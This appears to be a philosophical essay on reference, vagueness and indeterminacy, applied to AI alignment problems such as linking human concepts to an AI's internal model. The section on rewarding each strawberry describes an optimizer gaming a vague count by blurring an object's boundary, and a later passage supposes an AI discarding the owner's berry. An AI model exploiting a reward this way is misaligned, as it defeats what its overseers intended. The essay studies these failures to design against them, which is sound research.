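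Naturalness also favors simple rules over rules with exceptions. Lewis discusses "quaddition", an operation invented by Saul Kripke that matches addition for small numbers but gives 5 whenever a number exceeds some bound. A pupil who has only added small numbers has done nothing that rules out quadding. Lewis holds that the pupil nevertheless means addition, because quaddition is less natural and would need something positive in its favor. Similarly, photographs taken inside the refrigerator cannot rule out the infridge, but on Lewis's view the phrase refers to the strawberry by default. His view concerns what a phrase means, though, and an AI trained on the photographs might still generalize wrongly.

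The same basis does not rule out Quine's alternatives. In a footnote, Lewis says that rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts seem only a little less eligible than rabbits, if at all. Strawberry stages likewise have the same skin, chemistry and abrupt edges as strawberries. The theory therefore excludes Putnam's lemon, and probably the infridge, but none of the three columns of the kitchen table. Lewis expected some moderate indeterminacy of this kind and did not think a realist should worry about it.

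Lewis also applied the theory to beliefs and desires, where the stakes are higher. Suppose an agent assigns each possible world a probability *C* and a value *V*, and acts so as to maximize expected value. Take two worlds that are alike in everything the agent observes and does, except that the berry on the plate is real in one and wax in the other:

| | *C* and *V* for the real berry | *C* and *V* for the wax berry | Contribution to expected value |
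|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible interpretation | 0.09 and 10 | 0.01 and 0 | 0.9 |
| Swapped interpretation | 0.01 and 0 | 0.09 and 10 | 0.9 |

On the swapped interpretation, the agent wants wax and is fairly confident of having it. The two interpretations predict the same behavior because they give the same total probability and expected value. Lewis adds a principle of charity to exclude the swapped one, presuming that a subject's beliefs and desires are reasonable given the subject's history.

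This presumption of reasonableness is mild when applied to a neighbor, but applied to an AI it takes for granted what an engineer wants to find out, such as whether the AI values real strawberries or only convincing ones. Lewis would say that the presumption is part of what it is for a state to have content, not a hopeful guess about psychology. Even so, it is much less clear what counts as reasonable for something with a trained network's history than for a neighbor.

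### Whether "strawberry" is natural enough

For Lewis, the most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as charge and mass, and other properties are less natural the longer the chain of definitions connecting them to these. Nobody has written out the chain for "strawberry", but it must be extremely long. "Body that is nine tenths water" has a much shorter chain and is therefore more natural, but it would be a poor interpretation of "strawberry" because it also covers cucumbers. A theory that trades fit against naturalness has to explain why naturalness never outweighs fit when it shouldn't. Lewis called the terms of this trade-off vague and gave no formula for them.

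*Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* considers several ways to make the theory more credible. Large-scale kinds might be natural in their own right, however long their physical definitions. Naturalness might be comparative and unrelated to length of definition. Or eligibility might be "parochial", depending on what is natural by local standards. The parochial version deals best with strawberries, which matter far more to people and birds than to physics, but it gives up the objectivity that was the theory's main attraction. If eligibility is relative to a community's standards, an AI might have different standards.

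Naturalness also can't settle which of two perfect duplicates a name refers to. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* notes that Lewis defined perfect duplicates by the perfectly natural properties they share. An atom-for-atom replica of Ruby therefore has every intrinsic property that made Ruby a good candidate, so only use can decide between them. For instance, the owner may have been looking at Ruby and not the replica when giving the name.

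Even on Lewis's objective version, an AI's best candidate might differ from ours. The scale of naturalness would be the same for everyone, but the AI's internal states would respond to different evidence and guide different actions, so a different candidate could fit them best. Naturalness in Lewis's sense is also different from how easily a network can represent something. A network trained on photographs might represent "red and cone-shaped" much more easily than "strawberry".

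### Contents that people may lack

*AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (Cappelen and Dever 2024) describes how large the mismatch could be. Suppose lifespans in a community are falling and nobody knows why. An AI searches medical records, weather data, traffic and social media, and identifies a factor present in some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor might be an unknown disease, or something for which people have no category. If the AI then prints "Lucie is high risk", that does not guarantee it means that Lucie is high risk, since it could be using English words to express its own contents.

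They doubt that Quine's method would always work on such a system. The translator may find that no human category sorts things as the AI does. The method also assumes a subject with beliefs and desires, which the AI might not have. They suggest two remedies. In *bridging*, people match the alien content to whichever human content is closest to it or plays the most similar role. In *integration*, people acquire the alien content, perhaps by introducing a word and stipulating that it applies wherever the AI's category does. Integration might help someone learn what the AI has discovered about lifespans. A request about a strawberry needs the reverse, because the user wants the AI to act on the human category.

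In *AI and Alien Languages*, Matti Eklund considers an unfamiliar category a fairly mild form of strangeness. Philosophers' standard example is "grue", which applies to things that are green and observed before some future date, or blue and not observed before then. "Grue" is still a predicate, which is a familiar kind of word. Eklund reserves "alien" for deeper differences, such as a language that has no names or predicates, only words of some other kind, or one whose nearest equivalents of sentences are not true or false. He borrows an example from Agustín Rayo in which strings of symbols narrow down how the world might be, much as coordinates locate a point, although no symbol refers to a thing or describes one.

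If an AI represented a kitchen in this way, its model could determine whether there was a strawberry on the plate without containing anything that represented the strawberry. The linking problem would then fail Hadamard's existence condition if we insisted on matching objects with objects. Wentworth's translation *f* does not require such matches. It maps a whole state of the AI's model to a whole state of the person's, so it could exist even if no part of the AI's state corresponded to the strawberry.

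Eklund's case that alien languages are possible is short. According to a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article on his book *Alien Structure*, it amounts to "Why not?", backed by the thought that it would be a miracle if every possible language resembled the ones people happen to know. That is a fair argument for possibility, but it provides little evidence about actual AI systems. A sentence's appearance can also mislead about its structure. "Socrates Plato" looks like an alien sentence, but by convention it could mean that Socrates is Plato. Conversely, a language model's fluent English might have an unfamiliar underlying structure. Eklund calls this speculative, since a general learning system could learn English with its usual structure. He finds less reason to expect familiar structure in a language that AI systems develop for themselves.

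### Whether language models refer to strawberries

Philosophers disagree about whether the word "strawberry" refers to anything when a language model produces it. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that it can, drawing on the causal-historical theory of names. They argue that a speaker needs only to have picked up a word from a community that uses it, and can refer to something while being wrong about it, like Kripke's speakers in the Gödel case. A model trained on human text has also picked up its words from a community.

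Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reply that borrowing a word requires an intention to use it as others do. Kripke himself pointed out that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that intentions settle what ambiguous words mean. If Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying mammal and says "a bat is stuck in the window", she has said something false, even if everyone around her charitably takes her to mean the cricket bat. They conclude that a system without such intentions says nothing, although people can still learn truths from its output.

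Their argument that models lack these intentions is less convincing. They point out that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the text is about caves or cricket. That is true of the vector that enters the network, but later layers combine it with the surrounding words, so the resulting states differ. They also assume training on text alone, whereas many current models learn from images as well. Their better point is that a set of vectors, like a set of marks on paper, can be interpreted in indefinitely many ways. But this is Putnam's argument again, and it would also apply to the neurons in Sita's brain unless something else fixes what those neurons represent.

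Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, take a middle position. They hold that language models have no direct access to the world and get around the problem of grounding by exploiting text that people have already grounded. Their formal framework has a useful consequence for ambiguous requests. Let *h* be a person's situation, *p*(*h*) the prompt the person types, and *H*(*h*) the set of conclusions that reliable human sources would support in that situation. If several situations lead to the same prompt *q*, the model is safe only if it keeps to

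⋂ *H*(*h*), taken over every *h* with *p*(*h*) = *q*

An AI should assert only what holds on every reading of a question. A shopkeeper and a cook might both type "How much does this strawberry weigh?", with the shopkeeper including the green cap and the cook leaving it out. No exact weight is correct on both readings, so the sensible response is to ask about the cap.

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) finds the appeal to inherited use powerful but too thin if it reduces reference to a single historical line from an output back through the training data to a human use and then to an object. The appeal also leaves a gap for the linking problem. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right that a model's word "strawberry" refers to exactly what ours does, the word inherits whatever indeterminacy ours has, and the shared reference doesn't establish which of the model's internal variables its planning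 relies on when it moves a strawberry.

### What inspection adds

Quine's linguist could only watch and ask questions. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts this with two other versions of the task. Lewis's version starts from all the physical facts about a person. A third version, for AI, starts from the computational facts, which include the network's structure, weights, activations and history, along with relevant facts about its surroundings. Lewis's version was never practical for a person, but engineers can have nearly all the computational facts about an AI, and they can alter the system to see what it would do. Chalmers proposes using these facts for *thought logging*, a running record of what a system believes, wants and supposes. Thought logging has to identify the system's attitude as well as the active concepts, because "no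 strawberries are left" might be something the AI believes or something it is trying to bring about.

Deriving such a record from the computations requires a theory of what makes a state represent one thing and not another. Chalmers groups the main proposals under two principles. On the first, a state represents what it carries *information* about, so a unit that responds to strawberries represents strawberries. On the second, a state represents whatever its *use* in guiding later processing and behavior is directed at. Information seems to work better for perception and use for abstract concepts, although theories based on use often don't fully determine what a state represents. Many philosophers now combine the two.

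Chalmers also discusses *narrow content*, which depends only on a system's internal states. Narrow content may be enough for many purposes. For example, "the clear liquid around here" can stand in for "water". But it could not distinguish Ruby from the replica. Two identical AIs, one facing Ruby and the other facing the replica, would have the same narrow content, so an engineer who cares about Ruby has to examine the kitchen as well as the network.

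A defender of indeterminacy can say that all this only adds more structure to interpret. Lewis had already granted the interpreter every fact about the brain, and he still thought that anything written there could be misread as an instruction to quadd. The objection is correct but incomplete, because rival interpretations differ in what they predict. If the lemon were the referent, changing the variable should change what the gripper does to the lemon. If the infridge were the referent, something in the model should change when the berry leaves the refrigerator. An engineer can check both predictions, so inspection supplies facts that bear on the choice in these cases, provided we accept Lewis's point that a real causal connection is more than another sentence to interpret.

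No such check can separate strawberries from strawberry stages. If an engineer finds a single variable that persists from one camera frame to the next, it seems to represent a lasting berry, but someone following Quine can say that it represents a series of stages. The two interpretations agree about every action in every situation, so the difference does not matter for putting a strawberry on a plate, and such differences don't count under the uniqueness condition.

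The interpretations agree only when someone applies each one as a whole. In the table for the kitchen example, the column about stages translates "two strawberries" correctly because it changes "two" along with "strawberry". An engineer who links words to a network one at a time could take "strawberry" from that column and "two" from the column about whole berries. An AI told to put two strawberries on the plate could then put one there and wait a moment, because two stages of the same berry would count as two strawberries.

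## Vague boundaries and what an optimizer does with them

An AI that counts stages as strawberries can get two strawberries from one berry by waiting. If it counts collections of molecules, it doesn't have to wait, because one berry with a fuzzy surface provides a vast number of candidates at once. This raises a puzzle that Peter Unger introduced in 1980 as the *problem of the many*. Lewis (1999), in *Many, but almost one*, illustrates it with a cloud whose droplets thin out gradually towards the edge, so that many collections of droplets have an equal claim to be the cloud. There is only one cloud, but if all these collections are clouds, there are a great many, and if their competing claims rule them all out, there are none.

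Unger concluded that there are no clouds. Other philosophers accept that there are many clouds where we would count one, and say that people normally ignore most of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many*, Ned Markosian holds that only one of the collections composes anything, and that nothing deeper explains why it is that one. Wiggins's distinction between a strawberry and its matter doesn't obviously help. Lewis objects that a cat's thousand or so candidate collections of matter all weigh, move and purr like a cat, so adding a further thing that they constitute only adds one more cat-like thing.

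### Rewarding an agent for each candidate

Suppose an AI earns one point for every strawberry on a plate, and every candidate qualifies. If berry *i* has *k*ᵢ borderline molecules, each of which can be in or out, the AI's reward is

*R* = Σᵢ 2^(*k*ᵢ)

A berry with 10 borderline molecules scores 1,024 points. Adding a second berry like it brings the total to 2,048. Making 10 more molecules borderline on the first berry instead brings the total to 1,048,576, the same as 1,024 of the original berries. An AI with this reward would therefore gain more by dampening the skin of the berry it already has than by growing another. Yudkowsky's request for two strawberries also fails under this count, because a single berry with exactly one borderline molecule would satisfy it, while two ordinary berries would count as more than two.

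Nobody would choose this reward deliberately, but similar counts arise by accident. Software that finds objects in photographs often reports the same berry several times with slightly different outlines, so programmers add a step to remove the duplicates.

Lewis has a philosophical counterpart to that step. He treats identity and complete separateness as the two ends of a scale, with degrees of overlap in between. Any two candidates for the berry with 20 borderline molecules differ by at most 20 molecules out of roughly 6 × 10²³, so they are *almost identical*. Writing *S* for "is a strawberry on the plate" and ≈ for almost-identity, "there is one strawberry" becomes

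∃*x* (*Sx* ∧ ∀*y* (*Sy* → *y* ≈ *x*))

This is true however many molecules are loose. To count higher, one can use the size of the largest group of candidates in which no two are almost identical. An optimizer scored on this count gains a point by growing another berry, but nothing by blurring the boundary of an existing one.

The rule needs a threshold for "almost". Lewis leaves it open, which is sensible in ordinary talk, but an optimizer could exploit any fixed threshold. Suppose two candidates are almost identical if they share at least 99% of their combined matter. The AI could half-detach ten quarter-gram lumps from a 20-gram berry, leaving it unclear whether each lump is still part of the berry. There are 1,024 ways to include or exclude the lumps, and any two differ by more than 1%, so the count goes back up to 1,024.

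Lewis knew that almost-identity doesn't cover every case. Fred's house with its garage and Fred's house without it are too different to be almost identical, but Fred has only one house. The strawberry's cap raises the same difficulty. In a footnote, Lewis describes another way of counting, which includes only things that don't overlap. If someone draws both diagonals of a square, it is fair to say there are four triangles, although pairs of these also form four larger ones.

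Dan López de Sa makes this idea central to his solution. It counts a berry with half-detached lumps as one, because all 1,024 candidates share the berry's core. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people don't always count this way, since three routes to an office may all begin with the same driveway and still count as three. Townhouses that share walls are also counted separately. The rule might also count two berries that have grown together as one, but an AI rewarded for each strawberry would have no incentive to cause that error.

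### Three accounts of a vague boundary

Unlike counting by overlap, Lewis's other solution explains the berry's vague boundary, by treating vagueness as indecision about meaning. English speakers never chose one collection of molecules for "the strawberry" to refer to, and would have gained nothing by choosing. A *sharpening* is one way of making all the missing choices while respecting what speakers have settled. On the *supervaluationist* account, a sentence is super-true if it is true on every sharpening, super-false if it is false on every sharpening, and otherwise neither.

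Sharpenings also have to respect connections between cases. If one pile of sand counts as a heap, so does a slightly larger pile of the same shape. Similarly, two massively overlapping collections are never both strawberries on the same sharpening. "There is exactly one strawberry on the plate" is therefore super-true, although no particular collection is the strawberry on every sharpening. Lewis admits this is peculiar and compares it to owing someone a horse without owing any particular horse.

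An AI can rely on super-true sentences without choosing a sharpening. For example, if a berry weighs 20 grams with its cap and 19 without, it weighs more than 18 grams whether or not the cap is part of it. But the account assumes that each sharpening contains only one strawberry per berry, and someone has to build that constraint into the AI.

*Epistemicists* think that one collection really is the strawberry and that nobody can find out which. The way people use the word presumably fixes the boundary, but too intricately for anyone to trace. On this view, an AI should treat the boundary as one more unknown fact, assigning probabilities to the possible boundaries and weighing its options accordingly. Searching for the right one would waste its time.

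Other philosophers locate the vagueness in the strawberry itself. Peter van Inwagen, who holds that organisms exist but fruit doesn't, allows something to be part of an organism to a degree, such as 0.7. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Hud Hudson's objection that this increases the number of candidate objects. There are 2ⁿ ways to include or exclude *n* molecules, but infinitely many ways to assign each of them a degree. Van Inwagen replies that the other candidates don't exist, which is close to Markosian's appeal to an unexplained fact.

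Lewis doubts that he can conceive of a vague object. He can picture many precise objects, one precise object with a hidden boundary, or something that fades gradually like a patch of light, but he thinks each picture replaces vagueness with some kind of precision. But being unable to picture vague objects is weak evidence against them. If strawberries are vague in themselves, neither better measurements nor a better account of what "strawberry" means will give an AI an exact boundary, and its designers need a rule for how it should act without one.

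### Evans's proof

The best-known argument against vagueness in the world is about identity and comes from *Can There Be Vague Objects?* (Evans 1978). Let *a* be Ruby and *b* the berry that a machine has rebuilt from Ruby's pulp, and let ∇ mean "it is indeterminate whether".

1. ∇(*a* = *b*). It is indeterminate whether Ruby is the rebuilt berry. (assumption)
2. x̂[∇(*x* = *a*)]*b*. The rebuilt berry has the property of being indeterminately identical to Ruby. (from 1)
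3. ¬∇(*a* = *a*). It is not indeterminate whether Ruby is Ruby.
4. ¬x̂[∇(*x* = *a*)]*a*. Ruby lacks the property mentioned in line 2. (from 3)
5. ¬(*a* = *b*). Ruby is not the rebuilt berry. (from 2 and 4, by Leibniz's law)

The argument began by assuming that a question had no determinate answer, and ends by answering it. To get a formal contradiction, Evans adds a "definitely" operator, Δ. If "definitely" behaves like "necessarily" in a strong system of modal logic called S5, one can put Δ in front of each of the first four lines and derive

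5′. Δ¬(*a* = *b*). Definitely, Ruby is not the rebuilt berry.

This is inconsistent with line 1.

The proof seems to show too much, since many identity sentences look indeterminate. On Lewis's reading, Evans accepted that they are and was showing that their indeterminacy comes from language. Suppose "Ruby" refers on one sharpening to something that ended when the machine crushed it, and on another to something that came back. "Ruby is the rebuilt berry" is then indeterminate, but only because of the name. It doesn't follow that any object has the property in line 2, so the proof fails at that step. Someone who thinks that the names are precise and the world is vague can't block the proof this way.

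Lewis soon began defending this interpretation in several letters that led to a 1988 article, according to a University of Manchester page about his correspondence. In one letter, he repairs the last step by keeping the plain version of each line and adding the "definitely" version to it. He also grants that anyone can escape refutation by changing enough of their logic, so philosophers may have to settle for agreeing on what accepting each theory requires them to give up.

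*Evans' Argument and Vague Objects* (2021) argues that Mount Everest plainly has no precise boundary, so something must be wrong with Evans's proof, and constructs a model of vague objects. *Multiple Actualities* defends an account of vague identity in the world that is meant to be immune to Evans's argument. The Everest example is less damaging to Evans than it looks, because a mountain could have a vague boundary and still be definitely distinct from every precisely bounded heap of rock, in which case no identity would be indeterminate.

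The rebuilt berry raises a question of identity. If Lewis is right, that question can be open only because people haven't settled what "Ruby" refers to. Ruby's owner could answer it by deciding what the name refers to, but scanning the berry couldn't answer it.

### Choosing when the goal is indeterminate

An AI may have to act before the owner decides. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, develops a theory for such cases that doesn't depend on where the indeterminacy comes from. His main example uses a machine called the Cabinet, borrowed from van Inwagen. Alpha walks in, Omega walks out, and it is indeterminate whether they are the same person. Alpha cares only about himself. Before entering, he can spend his money on a party or invest it so that Omega becomes rich.

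| | If Alpha is Omega | If Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Decline | +10 | −90 |

If the machine gave Alpha a 50% chance of survival, he could average each row, getting 0 for investing and −40 for declining, so he should invest. But Alpha is not waiting to learn which column is correct, and Williams develops a view on which he shouldn't average at all. Under a rule called *Caprice*, an act is permissible if and only if it is best on some sharpening, so Alpha may do either. Under a further rule, *Randomize*, he chooses arbitrarily, with chances that match the proportion of sharpenings on which each act is best.

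Williams presents this as a model to explore and only sketches an argument for it. If Alpha always declined to invest, however large Omega's prize, he would be acting as if Omega were definitely someone else, and if he always invested, as if Omega were definitely himself. Investing only above a certain prize suggests that he is either ignorant of a hidden fact or treating survival as a matter of degree.

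An AI told to look after Ruby faces a similar choice when nobody has decided whether the rebuilt berry is Ruby. Suppose the owner would like the berry off the counter if it isn't Ruby. The utilities in the table are invented, and leaving the berry in place is assigned zero.

| Action | If the rebuilt berry is Ruby | If it is not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive cryogenic storage | 100 | −60 | 20 |
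| Ordinary freezing | 70 | −10 | 30 |
| Refrigerator | 20 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Leave it on the counter | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Throw it away | −80 | 15 | −32.5 |

An AI that maximizes under the first sharpening chooses cryogenic storage. An AI that averages the two sharpenings with equal weight freezes the berry. An AI that moves the berry off the counter only for an option that is better under both sharpenings uses the refrigerator.

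Averaging suits an epistemicist, who can treat the weights as probabilities. Freezing ranks highest as long as the weight on the rebuilt berry being Ruby is between about 0.23 and 0.63. But a supervaluationist has no obvious reason to weight the sharpenings equally, or to average them at all.

Caprice allows cryogenic storage or the bin and forbids everything in between. Williams accepts this consequence in a much more serious case. If it is indeterminate whether a patient is still alive, doctors may give the expensive treatment, which is best if the patient is alive, or no treatment, which is best if the patient is dead, but they may not compromise on a cheap, mediocre one. This is hard to accept even in the doctors' case, and it seems worse for an AI. Alpha is at least deciding arbitrarily about his own goal, whereas the AI would be deciding for the owner and might throw Ruby away.

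An AI that acts only where every sharpening agrees is more cautious, but the result depends on the starting point. If the berry were already in the bin, no alternative would be better on both sharpenings, so the AI would leave it there.

Caprice has a further problem with sequences of choices. Suppose Alpha invests and the broker then offers half his money back to cancel the deal. Cancelling is best if Alpha is not Omega, so Caprice seems to allow it, but Alpha would then be worse off on both sharpenings than if he had declined at the start. Williams's remedy is to keep track of which sharpenings are still live. Once Alpha invests, every sharpening on which investing was a mistake drops out, so he has to keep to his choice. An AI would need a similar rule, or it might pay for cryogenic storage on Monday, treating the berry as Ruby, and discard the berry on Tuesday, treating it as not Ruby.

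Adam Elga found a harder case, in which someone pays Alpha a little to put off the decision. Alpha knows that he will later choose at random. On one sharpening, delaying is worth 56 and investing now is worth 100. On the other, delaying is worth −94 and declining now is worth −90. Delay is therefore not the best option on either sharpening. Yet whichever option Alpha chooses now, he could have had the same option plus the payment by delaying. Williams agrees that Alpha should delay, and considers ranking whole plans instead of single acts, or having Alpha genuinely make up his mind when he chooses. Correcting this matters for AI, because a rule that counted against waiting would also count against giving the owner time to decide.

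### Whether a safe reporter needs a true boundary

A planner could avoid some of these choices by staying away from doubtful cases. Alignment researchers have debated whether that is possible when discussing ARC's search for a reporter that gives true answers about, say, a diamond in a vault. Suppose a general method for finding such reporters guaranteed that a reporter never wrongly answers yes, though it may wrongly answer no. Suppose it also guaranteed that the reporter correctly answers yes in at least one case that people cannot judge for themselves.

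Let *B*₀ be the cases in which people can already answer yes, and *B*₁ those in which the new reporter does. Neither set contains an error, so *B*₀ ∪ *B*₁ doesn't either. This larger set provides training data for another model and another reporter, whose correct answers enlarge it again. If suitable models never run out, the process can stop only when a reporter answers every case correctly, but nobody has proved that this would happen.

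The researchers found their own conclusion suspicious. "Every case" includes situations so strange that people would have to revise their concepts, and how they revise them depends on what they want. For instance, the organizers of a paragliding event sorted pilots into licensed and unlicensed until a very experienced foreign pilot arrived without a local licence. They could have redrawn the distinction in several reasonable ways, and they chose according to their purposes. But the training examples contained only answers to factual questions, so it is puzzling how the reporter could have learned anyone's purposes. The researchers hoped to use this puzzle to prove that such methods are impossible, but did not find a proof.

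Critics replied that the puzzle comes from assuming a true boundary that covers every case. The correct answers might form a *partial function*, one that gives no value for some inputs. If someone takes a diamond apart and reassembles it, the reporter can output "ambiguous". A planner searching for a plan that gets a clear "yes" will then choose a different one. Another critic noticed that the argument first excluded ambiguous cases but later counted them among those the reporter could answer.

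The defenders answered that deciding when to abstain also requires knowing what people value. Suppose a surgical robot turns a pet dog into its exact mirror image. Every organ works, so the dog seems healthy, but its molecules now have the wrong handedness for digesting any food on Earth, and it starves. A mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original. The reporter can't learn from the geometry alone that it should abstain about the dog but answer about the diamond.

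The critics seem right that safety doesn't require a verdict on everything. An AI asked for one strawberry can pick a berry that grew on a plant and has never been pulp. The dog example shows that the AI still has to know roughly where to stop, and its training examples may not teach it that. Stopping too early would only make it less useful, so its makers can leave a wide margin, and it matters little that the margin's edge is also vague. This works less well if the AI is told to make as many strawberries as possible. It will then look for the easiest thing to make that still gets a clear yes, which is likely to be right next to the cases where the reporter should abstain.

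### Clusters with unclear edges

John Wentworth argues that a concept can be precise even when its boundary is not. Suppose some measurements form a bell-shaped cluster with a mean of 3.55 and a variance of 2.08. It may be unclear whether a measurement of 6.5, about two standard deviations from the mean, belongs to the cluster. But with 10,000 measurements that clearly belong, the standard error of the mean is about 0.014. On this view, an AI has to find the cluster and its parameters, and it can do so without classifying every point.

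Wentworth was replying to a critic who had asked whether an acorn, a seedling, a fallen trunk, or a log without its bark is a tree. He thinks these are the wrong questions. The word "tree" corresponds to a recurring pattern, and logs belong to it to the extent that one can learn about trees from them.

The critic answered that someone who calls a log a tree on one occasion and not on another may be using two related concepts rather than approximating one. With limited data, AIs with different architectures may also learn different clusters. Someone else objected that the bell shape is a simplifying assumption. Wentworth agrees that people's models are only approximate, and wants the AI to aim at the pattern that people are gradually learning about. He also concedes that finding an architecture that learns the right patterns from realistic amounts of data is a central unsolved problem.

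Wentworth's claim explains how a link to "strawberry" can be stable even though nobody can say exactly what counts as a strawberry. Such a link is enough for a request that any typical strawberry would satisfy. But if the AI is rewarded for each strawberry, it has to decide whether each doubtful item counts, and the parameters of the cluster don't include a cut-off.

### When drawing the line is a judgement of value

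Yudkowsky's diamond maximizer is an example of such a cut-off. Its designers defined carbon before anyone knew about neutrons. The AI then discovers carbon-14, which is heavier than ordinary carbon because it has two more neutrons, but forms the same chemical bonds. The AI already knows everything relevant about the atom, so learning more physics won't settle whether it should count carbon-14 as carbon. That depends on what the AI should care about.

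He thinks people face the same kind of question about chimpanzees. They were used to valuing whole human minds, then learned that minds have parts and that chimpanzees have some of them. Chimpanzees can reason about means and ends and feel empathy, but they have a smaller frontal cortex and no recursive language, the kind that nests one phrase inside another. Someone could know all this and still ask how much chimpanzees matter. If an AI redefined "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities to make its model more accurate, the new definition would also decide whether chimpanzees count as persons, which is a moral question.

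Yudkowsky suggests that the AI could carry its goal over to the clear cases, such as ordinary carbon-12, and ask its programmers about the rest. He also points out that the AI needs a way to find its programmers. If its goal describes them as made of carbon atoms, and its new physics contains only quantum fields, it may not know whom to ask.

The programmers may not have an answer either. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams considers cases where it is indeterminate what someone morally ought to do, and compares three categories of theory about how to guide that person. In *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, Williams argues that choosing when one's values conflict is a form of choosing under indeterminacy. A person torn between the interests of chimpanzees and the benefits of medical research would then be in much the same position as Alpha outside the Cabinet.

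The diamond maximizer can leave the doubtful cases alone and still make almost as much diamond, since only about one carbon atom in a trillion in living things is carbon-14. A laboratory deciding whether to experiment on a chimpanzee can't set the question aside so easily. While it puts the experiment off, it is treating the chimpanzee's interests as weighty enough to stop the research.

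## When two accurate models must share a concept

The diamond maximizer had to ask about carbon-14 because its new physics included a distinction that its old goal did not mention. Any agent whose goal is stated in one model's terms faces this sort of problem when it adopts another model. As Quine stressed, rival theories with very different contents can make the same predictions, so accurate prediction alone does not guarantee that the old terms carry over. Several mathematical results establish what else is needed.

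### A corridor with one more cell

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and moving into an end wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells.

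An agent with old utility function *U* needs a map φ from the new cells to the old ones, so that it can score a new cell *c* by *U*(φ(*c*)). This map plays the same role as Wentworth's translation *f* in the pointers problem. De Blanc allows φ to assign each new cell a probability distribution over old cells, and fits a second map from the old cells to the new ones. A good pair of maps lets each model simulate the other. For example, the result of moving left in the five-cell corridor can be predicted by translating the present cell into the four-cell model, moving left there and translating the result back. The answer should be close to what the five-cell model predicts directly, and the two models should also make matching predictions about what the agent will see.

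A program searched for such maps from random starting points and got stuck at several different solutions. The best of ten runs gave this translation:

| New cell | Old cell |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The agent's goal survives, since the right end is still worth 1 and every other cell 0.

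Despite the even split for the middle cell, the agent may know that it is in the third of five cells. There is no fact about which of the four old cells that is. If its goal had been to stand in the old third cell, the middle cell would have been worth 0.496 and the fourth cell 1, so it would have gone to the fourth. The method averages over an indeterminacy as if it were ignorance. Williams thought this was a mistake, but it does no harm when a cell with a clear translation is available.

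De Blanc's method relies heavily on the assumption that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same. A corridor is symmetric, so if neither the actions "left" and "right" nor the views of the two ends kept their meaning from one model to the next, a map that reversed the corridor would fit as well as the correct one, and the agent could go to the wrong end. Keeping the meaning of either the actions or the views fixed would rule this out.

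Matching the two models' states by how they look and respond to actions would not be enough to keep track of Ruby, the berry from the earlier cases, once an atom-for-atom replica lies beside it. Suppose both models have one state with Ruby on the left and the replica on the right, and another with the two reversed. These states look the same and respond to every action in corresponding ways. A map between the models that swaps the two states therefore scores as well as one that doesn't, so this method cannot ensure that "Ruby" refers to the same berry in both models.

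De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it would take too much computation for large models. He also leaves open what to do if the agent gets new sensors, or if the two models divide time into steps of different lengths.

### Variables that any rival model must determine

De Blanc's method compares two particular models. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) instead look for a property of one agent's variable that guarantees a translation whatever model the other agent has.

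Their two agents, Alice and Bob, observe *X*₁ and *X*₂, which could be photographs of opposite sides of one strawberry. Each agent explains the photographs with a latent variable, and the two models assign every pair of photographs the same probability. Alice wants to be sure that anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could work out the value of hers. Two conditions on a latent Λ matter here:

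- *Mediation*: *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given Λ, so that *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) *P*(*X*₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy*: either observable alone determines Λ, so that Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂.

*Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms* describes a mediator as containing essentially all the information that the observables share. The bias of a die, for example, mediates between rolls. A bicycle's color is redundant over small patches of its photograph, because any patch reveals the color. A *natural latent* is both a mediator and redundant. The standard example is the temperature of a gas, which is measurable from any sizeable portion. Once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one portion gives almost no information about a distant one.

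The central theorem is that a mediator determines whatever is redundant. Let Λ be a mediator and Λ′ a redundant variable. The argument for the exact case is short:

1. Suppose Λ has the value λ. Then *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent. (mediation)
2. So *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are independent too.
3. But both are equal to Λ′, so they always equal each other. (redundancy)
4. Two independent quantities that always equal each other cannot vary. So Λ′ has only one possible value when Λ = λ.

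Wentworth and Lorell assume that Bob's latent is a mediator, because a good model should explain why its observations are correlated. If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so Bob's latent determines it. If Alice is a person and Bob is an AI, the translation needed to solve the pointers problem must therefore exist for Alice's latent, however strange the AI's model is. Alice's latent may not determine Bob's, since his may contain a great deal that hers does not. If both latents are natural, each determines the other.

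No weaker condition would give Alice this guarantee. Bob can use *X*₁ as his latent, because once *X*₁ is known, *X*₂ provides no further information about it. He can also use *X*₂, for the same reason. Alice's latent must be a function of Bob's in both cases, so it must satisfy redundancy, meaning that it is a function of *X*₁ alone and also of *X*₂ alone.

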